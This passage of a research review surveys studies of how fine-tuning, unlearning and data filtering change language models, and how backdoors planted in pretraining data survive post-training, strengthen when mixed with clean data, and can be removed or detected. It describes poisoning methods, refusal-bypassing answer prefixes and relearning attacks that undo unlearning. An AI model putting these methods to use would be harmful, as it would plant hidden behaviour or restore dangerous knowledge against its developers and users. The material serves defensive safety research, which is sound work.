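Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without using the size of any dataset. They split the effect of a training step into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current behaviour. In the simplest case, with a single token to predict, the rebound force is

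rebound = −*A* × Σᵢ *a*ᵢ² + (1 − *A*) × Σᵢ *b*ᵢ²

Here *A* is the probability of an aligned answer, *a*ᵢ is the share of aligned answers that use token *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the corresponding share of the other answers. A negative value pushes the model away from alignment. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and its other answers are spread evenly over ten tokens. If every refusal uses the same token, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the refusals are also spread evenly over ten tokens, the rebound is only −0.08.

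This term includes neither pretraining nor the amount of data, and a model that mostly misbehaves gets a push towards alignment. The experiments match both predictions. Models trained to refuse with one fixed sentence lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later training used ordinary instructions. Huang and colleagues also misaligned models on purpose, and these recovered after a few training steps on good answers. The theory covers only short fine-tuning runs, and the researchers could not measure the two forces directly.

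They also checked whether a model that behaves as it did before has returned to its earlier state. They trained Gemma 2 2B on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until its safety score was back where it began. If the model had fully reverted, the safe answers would have become as improbable as they were at the start. In one run, the average log-probability per token of the safe answers was −1.38 before any safety training. After the unsafe training, it was −1.15 in a model that had received 128 steps of safety training and −1.04 in one that had received 1,024. Models with more safety training also relearned safe behaviour faster. Later training can evidently cover alignment, as alignment covers earlier tendencies.

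The trading-voyage experiment by Baines and colleagues is also evidence against dataset size as the deciding factor, because a few clear examples outweighed a far larger set of documents.

### Early evidence for a thin layer

Two older studies shaped the view that fine-tuning changes little. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small networks to count one letter in a string and then fine-tuned them to count another. In the fine-tuning data, the new letter's count was always one higher than the old letter's, so a network could succeed by counting the old letter and adding one, and many did. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the original ability, and a linear classifier could still read the old count from the internal vectors. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper. The effect was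 clearest when the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, fine-tuning changed more of the original computation.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that aligned and base models differed mostly in the first few tokens of their answers to harmful requests. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 69% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore learn to look safe by changing only its opening words, and it may still give a harmful answer if it is given a different opening.

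### How deep newer post-training goes

Developers can extend the effect further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, averaged over three models.

Some of the missing depth may be a failure to use information already present in the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through an answer, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal vectors at this marker separated harmful answers from harmless ones, more clearly as the answers grew longer. The signal was much weaker at the tokens of the answer itself.

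Older behaviour also persists after a model is trained to reason about safety before it answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained assistants with up to 14 billion weights on safety reasoning written by other models. When a trained model still gave an unsafe answer, its internal vectors were closer to those of the model before this training. Choosing the one of eight answers whose vectors were least similar to the earlier model's reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and by 22% to 48% in models that had also undergone reinforcement learning. In the models without reinforcement learning, it also lowered the mathematics score by 8% and the knowledge score by 11%. The starting models were already assistants, so the older behaviour may not come from pretraining. Pathmanathan and Huang also trained only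 small added matrices, which may have preserved more of the older behaviour than full training would.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that written reasoning contributes little to the decision to refuse. In four open reasoning models, a linear classifier predicted whether the model would refuse from the internal vector at the first reasoning token with 76% to 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The word at that position predicted almost nothing. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. These results show that the models decide early, but an early decision could still come from deep changes in how they process the request.

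Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, looked for where such changes occur in six open models. In one test, the models judged whether statements with and without negation were true. A linear classifier could recover the truth almost perfectly from every model, yet several base models answered badly, and post-training corrected them. In another test, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The information was again present, but post-training made the answers less accurate on average. By joining the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another, Laubrock found that the weights responsible were in the early layers for authorship and the middle layers for truth. Post-training had thus mostly changed how the models used information they already had, but the change was not confined to the layers near the output.

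### What long reinforcement learning changes

Short runs of reinforcement learning change few of a model's predictions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares a base model with 32 billion weights to two versions trained this way on problems with checkable answers. At more than 83% of token positions in one version and 98% in the other, the predictions were almost the same as the base model's. The few differences mattered a great deal, since inserting a small share of the trained model's choices into the base model's answers recovered the improvement, and the reverse swap removed it. Training on example answers changed predictions at far more positions.

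In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked how reinforcement learning changed a 1.5-billion-weight model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits internal vectors into more interpretable features. The features that strengthened most were related to formatting, such as breaks between steps. When the researchers strengthened these features in the original model, the share of correct answers in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after reinforcement learning (17.5%). In a related model, training corrected the answers to 29 school mathematics problems, all of which that model could already solve within 64 attempts before training.

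Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports larger gains from prolonged training of another 1.5-billion-weight model, including 54.8% on logic puzzles and 14.7% in mathematics. Long reinforcement learning can therefore add ability, but these studies don't measure whether it removes an old tendency. The largest commercial runs might change a model much more than any of these experiments did.

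### Telling replacement from covering

A quick return of the old behaviour isn't enough to show that it was still active. Some behaviours are easy for any model to learn, and a model may also keep parts of an old behaviour that no longer affect its answers but make relearning faster. Researchers therefore need a control model that never learned the behaviour. They can bring both models to the same score, give them the same new examples, and compare

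relearning ratio = steps needed by the control ÷ steps needed by the model that had the behaviour

A ratio near 1 would favour replacement, and a much higher one would show that some of the earlier learning remained. Jain and colleagues ran a small version of this test on models that write children's stories. They trained some models to stop writing plot twists and compared them with a control model whose pretraining stories had no twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist as the models learned to write them again. It covers only the training method that started level with the control.

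| Training steps | Trained out of twists | Never trained on twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The control needed more than 300 steps to reach the level the other model reached in 30. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories. However, the training loss showed the same pattern, and the control never reached the loss of the other models.

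Even a high ratio doesn't prove that the old behaviour is active underneath. Better evidence would be if the behaviour returned without any examples of it, after unrelated training or after researchers removed a few neurons, as in the counting networks. Researchers who test whether unlearning removes knowledge face the same problem.

For a tendency learned in pretraining, the control is a model pretrained without the relevant text, which few researchers can afford to train. Tice and colleagues already have both models, one pretrained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Researchers could train both to the same misalignment rate, then train one copy of each on the same harmless data and another copy on the same few misaligned examples. If the unfiltered model became misaligned no faster than the filtered one in either case, that would be good evidence that post-training had replaced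 what it learned from stories about AI.

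## Removing dangerous knowledge after training

A pretraining corpus contains facts that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer security. Developers can filter out that text, but only before pretraining, the most expensive stage of training. They can also train the finished model to lose the knowledge, which is called unlearning. Unlearning usually takes a short run on a small set of examples, but it may hide the knowledge instead of removing it, just as post-training may hide a tendency the model learned earlier.

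### How unlearning methods work

Most methods need two collections of text. The forget set represents the knowledge the developer wants to remove, and the retain set represents what the model should keep. The simplest method, gradient difference, minimizes

loss = −(next-token loss on the forget set) + (next-token loss on the retain set)

The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the correct next tokens in the forget set become less probable. Lowering a token's probability from 10% to 1% raises its loss by 2.3, and lowering it from 1% to 0.1% raises it by another 2.3, so training can raise the loss indefinitely while the rest of the model deteriorates. Maximum-entropy unlearning avoids this by training toward a fixed target on the forget set, which is equal probability for every token in the vocabulary.

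Other methods act on the model's internal vectors. The usual baseline is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. RMU moves the vectors at certain layers towards a random direction on the forget set, while keeping them close to the original model's on the retain set. A related method, circuit breaking, turns the forget-set vectors so that they are at right angles to their original direction.

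All these objectives reward changing how the model processes the forget set, and a shallow change can satisfy them. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), typical methods mostly shift the dominant directions of the model's internal vectors, and later training easily reverses this shift. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that unlearning often works by disrupting the model's focus on the key words in a question, which leaves the knowledge in place. Harsher training damages the knowledge more, but it also further damages the model's general ability.

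### Hidden and removed knowledge

The WMDP benchmark measures hazardous knowledge indirectly, with multiple-choice questions about related facts that are harmless in themselves. A successful unlearning run brings the score close to guessing, which shows only that the model no longer reliably answers these questions correctly in this format. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), models that did badly on direct questions had often kept the facts, and questions that required several linked facts often revealed them better than direct questions did.

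Deeb and Roger (2024) give a stricter definition in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. If unlearning had really removed this fact, the final weights would be no different, apart from random variation, had the true year been 1949. In symbols,

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the answer, *U*(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and *I* is the mutual information, the amount that one reveals about the other. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a test that could expose hidden facts without teaching the model the answers. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy under every method tested, as long as unlearning had left general ability nearly intact. The figure includes points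 from guessing. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, 88% of that would be 53%, or about four fifths of its margin over guessing.

More recent results are similar. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied a modest amount of further training to 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions. Some versions regained little, but general behaviour had already collapsed in those that unlearning had changed most.

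### Filtering the corpus in Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the alternative of leaving dangerous material out of the training data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents related to hazardous biology. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

The filter has two stages. A program first looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. More than 90% of the corpus contains too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier then reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove. The whole filter used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

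The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist catches, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The weak version uses the classifier during midtraining, where it removes only 5.0% of the documents. Both versions discard a lot of harmless science because the researchers preferred removing too much to missing dangerous material.

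Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models scored well below the unfiltered model on the first test and at the level of guessing on the second. They matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

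Circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model, did about as well as filtering. It scored slightly better on multiple choice and slightly worse when the options were hidden, so these tests gave little reason to run pretraining again.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text about the topic, more than ten times as much as the unlearned models withstood. O'Brien and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on ordinary text unrelated to the topic. The filtered models' hazardous knowledge didn't increase, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, which is good evidence that circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge.

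The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of what the models had processed in training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect finding suitable text to be the main obstacle, and note that WMDP, a fairly harmless substitute, cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were base models, and multiple-choice questions measure only part of what misuse would require.

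Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. In short runs of 293 updates, the filtered model's advantage could vanish, so missing information doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering stops a model from storing facts, but the model can still use them when they appear in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. With the summary, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such text, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination withstood every attack.

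A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a database of sensitive research for approved users only. A filtered model with a search tool can also find public information, but so can the person using it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for knowledge than for tendencies such as toxicity, because precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency doesn't depend on particular facts and can arise from almost any text.

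### Filtering individual tokens

Harmless documents can contain a few hazardous sentences, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, had the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

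Another experiment tested whether a model that knows little medicine can still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused these questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and it still answered other questions. The model trained on data with whole documents removed had trouble telling medical questions from other questions.

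Document filtering looked much less durable here than in *Deep Ignorance*. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the model treated with RMU, while the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports an even weaker result for document filtering, with a filtered model of 1 billion weights catching up after 100,000 tokens. Part of the gap with *Deep Ignorance* is probably due to how the studies measured recovery. Both medical studies used the loss on research papers, which a model can lower by picking up their style, while *Deep Ignorance* asked factual questions.

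Glarou and Jaggi added active suppression to the filter. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. This spreads the reversed training from gradient difference over the whole of pretraining. The resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its loss on general text was almost unchanged. Applying RMU to the filtered model after pretraining, using the same amount of medical text, raised the number of tokens needed to only 0.15 million. The advantage of suppression during pretraining grew with model size. At 113 million weights, the model needed only 3 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. The growth supports a suggestion in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that methods for resisting later changes might work better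 during pretraining.

### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who has already pretrained on everything has an option that takes more compute than ordinary unlearning. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes it, and begins with an experiment showing that a model's outputs are a poor guide to what it has stored. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and a clean one on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the clean model's predictions in both languages, until the two almost agreed. Judged by outputs, this is the best result unlearning could achieve. But when the researchers then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

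A new network, trained from random weights on the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the clean model. The remaining knowledge of Korean must therefore have come from the old weights, not from the clean model's predictions.

In practice there is no clean model to copy, so Lee and colleagues first apply ordinary unlearning and then distil the result into a new network. The new network learns what the unlearned model does and leaves most of the hidden ability behind. To save computing, they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

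new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.50 and a random number of 0.20 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher α removes more of the hidden ability but makes the repair take longer.

At its strongest setting, the method removed knowledge as durably as retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking every document. If the share of compute were the same for Olmo 3, whose base model took about 47 days to train, the repair would take 28 to 38 days, and the developer would then have to repeat post-training.

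Those results come from tasks such as removing Korean or multiplication from small models. On WMDP, with Google's Gemma 2 2B, the method slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short distillation run, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones to save running costs, and adding an unlearning step first would cost them little.

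### Knowledge in removable weights

Developers can also decide during pretraining where the model stores a subject. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea of letting certain data update only certain weights, which the developer deletes afterwards. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined this into selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and treats each text according to its label.

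| Text | Weights used to process it | Weights it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | all | reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | all except the reserved ones | all except the reserved ones |
| No reliable label | all | all |

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The training described in the second row prepares the model for this by getting the rest of the network to work without those weights.

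The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved weights specialize in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also changes them more than it changes the other weights. In a test with English and Spanish stories, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label, so a filter would have let them all through. After deletion, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

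Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. The table shows how much biology text each version needed before it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

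The masked model kept more knowledge of related subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, than the model trained with the stricter filter. It needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general ability as an ordinary model.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. To each layer, they added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run then yields many versions of a model, each with a different set of modules switched on. With complete labels, removing modules worked about as well as filtering at every model size. When half the labels were missing, a model with 800 million weights and the modules removed predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. A filtered model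 did as well as an ordinary model after 85%. The relearning tests used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would weaken the separation.

All of this requires a decision before pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts something similar in a finished mixture-of-experts model. It trains new hazardous knowledge into removable experts, and trains the other experts on general text with the removable ones left out. The method relies on the original experts gradually forgetting what they already know, so, as with unlearning, it is unclear whether hidden knowledge remains.

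### Adding knowledge and removing it

Removing a fact from a model is harder to verify than adding one, which a single question can confirm, because no test can fully confirm that a fact is gone. Training is also better suited to adding knowledge, since ordinary text supplies the exact next token to learn but doesn't show what a model would have predicted if it had never read about a subject. Only a model pretrained without the subject can supply those predictions, and Lee and colleagues found that even copying them wasn't enough. Replacing true facts with false ones doesn't solve the problem either. When O'Brien and colleagues added altered biology documents to midtraining, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology often rose, possibly because the documents made it easier for the models to guess.

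Restoring dangerous knowledge also takes much less training than removing it durably. In the Wikipedia experiment, training on 13 million tokens, or 0.35% of the text used to train the model, undid RMU. Lee and colleagues needed at least 60% of the compute for training a new model to make removal last as well as filtering.

Removal also damages harmless knowledge, because subjects overlap. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, every method that made models worse at medicine also made them worse at biology, though less so. To remove virology from a model, a developer has to decide where it ends and vaccine research begins, which isn't necessary when adding it.

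### Publishing the weights

While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can still respond to an incomplete removal by screening requests and answers, watching for misuse, and replacing the model with a better version. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, run them without those checks, and train them further. Developers have no way to recall all the existing copies, according to the International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote. A developer can release a corrected version, but anyone who wants the dangerous knowledge can keep the old one.

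Developers therefore have to finish removing the dangerous knowledge before release. Removable weights make this simpler because a company can delete the hazardous modules from the public version and keep the complete model for approved users. The deletion has to cover every published copy, including earlier checkpoints.

The safeguard must also withstand methods that nobody has thought of when the model is released. RMU was published in March 2024, and models treated with it scored low on hazardous questions. In October 2024, Deeb and Roger published evidence that most such knowledge was still in the weights. A developer who had released a model between those dates because of its low test score could have improved the next version, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

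## Backdoors planted in pretraining data

An outsider can plant a backdoor in a model by publishing poisoned text that ends up in a pretraining corpus. The hidden behaviour then appears only when an input contains its trigger. A developer who removes virology knowledge from a model knows what to look for, but may not know that a backdoor exists. Researchers plant backdoors on purpose to test whether later training repairs a flaw that nobody has noticed.

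Clean text in the same pretraining run offers little protection against poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They found that 250 poisoned documents had about the same effect on all of them, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reproduced two earlier backdoors in a model with 1.5 billion weights, during a run of 210 billion tokens that contained nine other experiments. This confirms that such backdoors form even when developers change the data in many other ways. The result concerns only the base model, so it remains unclear whether the backdoors survive post-training.

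### A backdoor that targeted training removed

Souly and colleagues also gave Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poisoned text had been spread through training, in a way the researchers could not explain.

The researchers then trained the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. The success rate (the share of triggered prompts that produced the hidden behaviour) fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been through ordinary instruction training.

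A similar repair of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed far fewer examples. Between 50 and 100 greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 it worked less than 30% of the time. But that backdoor came from fine-tuning, which probably stored it in relatively few weights, so repairing a backdoor from pretraining may take more examples.

These examples didn't need to contain the trigger, but the researchers had to know which behaviour to correct. The correction was also crude, since it taught the model to answer German speakers in English.

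### A backdoor that survived post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got a very different result. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and turned each model into an agent that writes terminal commands. The backdoor makes the agent issue an attacker's command. Post-training used clean data and had three stages: training on about 140,000 example responses, training on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks.

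The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted it as a success for the attacker if the command appeared at least once. If the chance on a single try is *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)³²

so a prompt with a 2% chance per try has a 48% chance of counting. This suits a deployed agent, which may meet the same trigger many times. The table shows the results for the largest model, averaged over three training runs. The stronger backdoor responds to ordinary text and the weaker one to a rare string.

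| After | Stronger backdoor | Weaker backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 0.4% |
| Example responses | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Preference pairs | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor's success rate was low after pretraining because the base model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent. The first clean training stage taught it that format, and the backdoor began to work. A developer who tests only the base model could therefore miss the backdoor.

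On a single try, the finished model issued the command 50.9% of the time with the stronger backdoor and 1.8% with the weaker one. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of triggering the command, about 44% of prompts would do so at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must be concentrated in a minority of prompts or training runs.

Both backdoors were stronger in larger models. The stronger one finished at 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, and the weaker one at 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. For the stronger backdoor, individual runs of the middle model ranged from 24% to 84%, so exactly how fast the effect grows with model size is uncertain. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they did not have the budget to test this. Their training also had no midtraining stage, which most current models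 go through.

### Why one repair worked and the other did not

The measure explains little of the difference, since the stronger backdoor still worked about half the time on a single try. The content of the clean data is a more likely explanation. The Pythia repair trained directly against the unwanted behaviour, while the agent's post-training taught general skills and never showed the model what to do when the trigger was present.

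Reinforcement learning is particularly weak against backdoors because it can only penalize what a model does during training. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples, so there was almost nothing to penalize. That is enough to explain why the backdoor survived post-training, without appealing to elasticity.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, where they varied only the corrective data. They trained backdoored models on ordinary web text for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens. When all the text was clean, the backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B stayed as strong as before. When 1% of the passages contained a known trigger followed by a normal continuation, the model learned to ignore that trigger.

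An earlier experiment also fits this pattern. According to Souly and colleagues, Yiming Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors that made a model write gibberish survived post-training, while those that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Safety training directly discourages compliance with harmful requests, but developers have no reason to include examples about gibberish in it.

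How the model learned the behaviour also matters. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the stronger backdoor finished at 92.7% when the poisoned text taught the link between trigger and command as a fact, and at 3.2% when it taught the link as a pattern of replies. They suggest that new conversations easily overwrite a pattern of replies, while a belief can survive because post-training never contradicts it. They did not test this hypothesis by giving the model examples that contradict the belief. Such a test would also show whether the kind of repair that worked on Pythia would work on these agents.

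A backdoor may remain in a model even when its success rate is near zero, much as knowledge can remain after unlearning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors with poisoned example responses, and clean preference training reduced the backdoors' success rate almost to zero. But when the preference data was also poisoned, the attack worked better than with either set of poisoned data alone. They conclude that clean training had deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it.

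### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data to a training set that contains poisoned examples can make a backdoor more effective, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples associated with answering in German, none of which contained any German, and the resulting model never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 clean examples of the same task, the model trained on the mixture answered 72% of triggered prompts in German and other prompts in English. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the extra training can't explain the result.

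Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't reveal what the behaviour depends on. The task and the trigger always occur together, and the model links the behaviour mainly to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour. That leaves the trigger as the only feature that distinguishes the poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that a triggered prompt brings out is

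*L* = 1 ÷ [ 1 + *c*/*n* + *c*/(*a* + *q* *m*) ]

Here *n* is the number of poisoned examples, *m* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* set how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises *L* to 0.76, while adding unrelated clean examples (*q* = 0) leaves it at 0.03. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the model predicts only the shape of the curve. It also does not explain why a very large number of poisoned examples can work without any clean data.

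The effect can also turn a safety measure into a trigger. Some developers put an instruction that asks for bad behaviour before bad training examples, so that the model won't behave that way without the instruction. After Qwen3-8B was trained only on such examples, which showed cheating on simple tasks, it gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions when the instruction was present. This rate rose to 15.7% when clean answers to similar tasks made up 80% of the data, though the rate under a normal prompt stayed near that of the original model. When the clean data was general instructions instead, the rate with the instruction present was 9.7%, and when it was school mathematics, the rate was 6.0%.

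Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned data in a single fine-tuning run on small models, and did not test pretraining. Their result therefore doesn't imply that clean training after poisoning strengthens a backdoor, and in Pythia such training weakened the backdoor. Their result does undermine the common practice of checking a suspicious dataset by training a trial model on it alone. The trial may show no effect even if adding the same dataset to a larger mixture would create a backdoor.

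### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Targeted training seems to require knowledge that the developer of a poisoned model lacks. Bouger and colleagues found a partial workaround: training a model to ignore one trigger often suppressed its other backdoors as well. They tested this on six models, most of them with eight backdoors each. The developers of one model, Gaperon 8B, had planted French and German backdoors during its original pretraining, and removing either one also removed the other. Removing a backdoor that the researchers had added later to force lower-case text weakened both.

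The effect depended on how similar the repairs were inside the model. For each component, the researchers measured how much a repair changed its output on triggered text, then compared the resulting lists of numbers:

distance = Σ over components | change from repair A − change from repair B |

A repair aimed at one backdoor usually removed a second one too, once it came close enough to the repair that would have removed the second directly. This helps explain the result, but a developer can't use it to check for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires knowing the trigger.

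Backdoors that made the model write one fixed sentence mostly survived repairs aimed at other types of backdoor. All the triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned only to ignore text of that form.

A developer can apply the idea by planting a backdoor with a known trigger and then removing it. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tried this on assistants with a hidden backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden backdoor's success rate fell from 83.8% to 1.0%, compared with 57.6% after ordinary safety training. With two quite different kinds of trigger, it fell to 7.1% and 2.0%. Conversation quality stayed about the same in Llama but fell from 4.6 to 4.0 out of 10 in Mistral 7B.

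The method requires the developer to guess what kind of behaviour the attacker wanted. Removing a known backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove one that produced harmful answers. A developer could plant and remove several kinds of backdoor, but this would take more resources and put the model's abilities at greater risk. Iwahana and colleagues did not test attackers who design a backdoor to resist this defence.

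Their hidden backdoors were planted during fine-tuning, as in much of the research on removing backdoors. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, compares several methods on fine-tuned models with 4 billion weights. Gaperon is especially useful evidence because its two backdoors were planted during pretraining, though both change the language of the output.

### What detection can establish

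Ordinary capability tests almost never reveal these backdoors. The poisoned Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean version on all eight benchmarks. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they wrote terminal commands about as well as the clean model did.

Testing more ordinary prompts doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger is missing from them. If 10,000 ordinary prompts produce no bad behaviour, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate of bad behaviour on such prompts is below about 0.03%, but this bound doesn't apply to prompts that contain the trigger. Clean training can make the trigger even harder to find by removing the model's responses to similar phrases. Pythia at first also switched to German after some phrases that resembled the trigger, and further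 clean pretraining quickly corrected this while the real backdoor faded slowly.

Specialized detectors look for unusual text in the input, try to reconstruct possible triggers, or search the model's internals for signs of a backdoor. Souly and colleagues point out that normal inputs also contain plenty of unusual text, so looking for it raises false alarms. This method is also likely to miss triggers made of ordinary text. If a detector finds a trigger that reliably produces the hidden behaviour, the tester can confirm it by running the model with the trigger.

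Developers can estimate how much a negative result is worth by planting backdoors in copies of the model and counting how many the detector finds. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and the detector finds 80% of the planted ones with no false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

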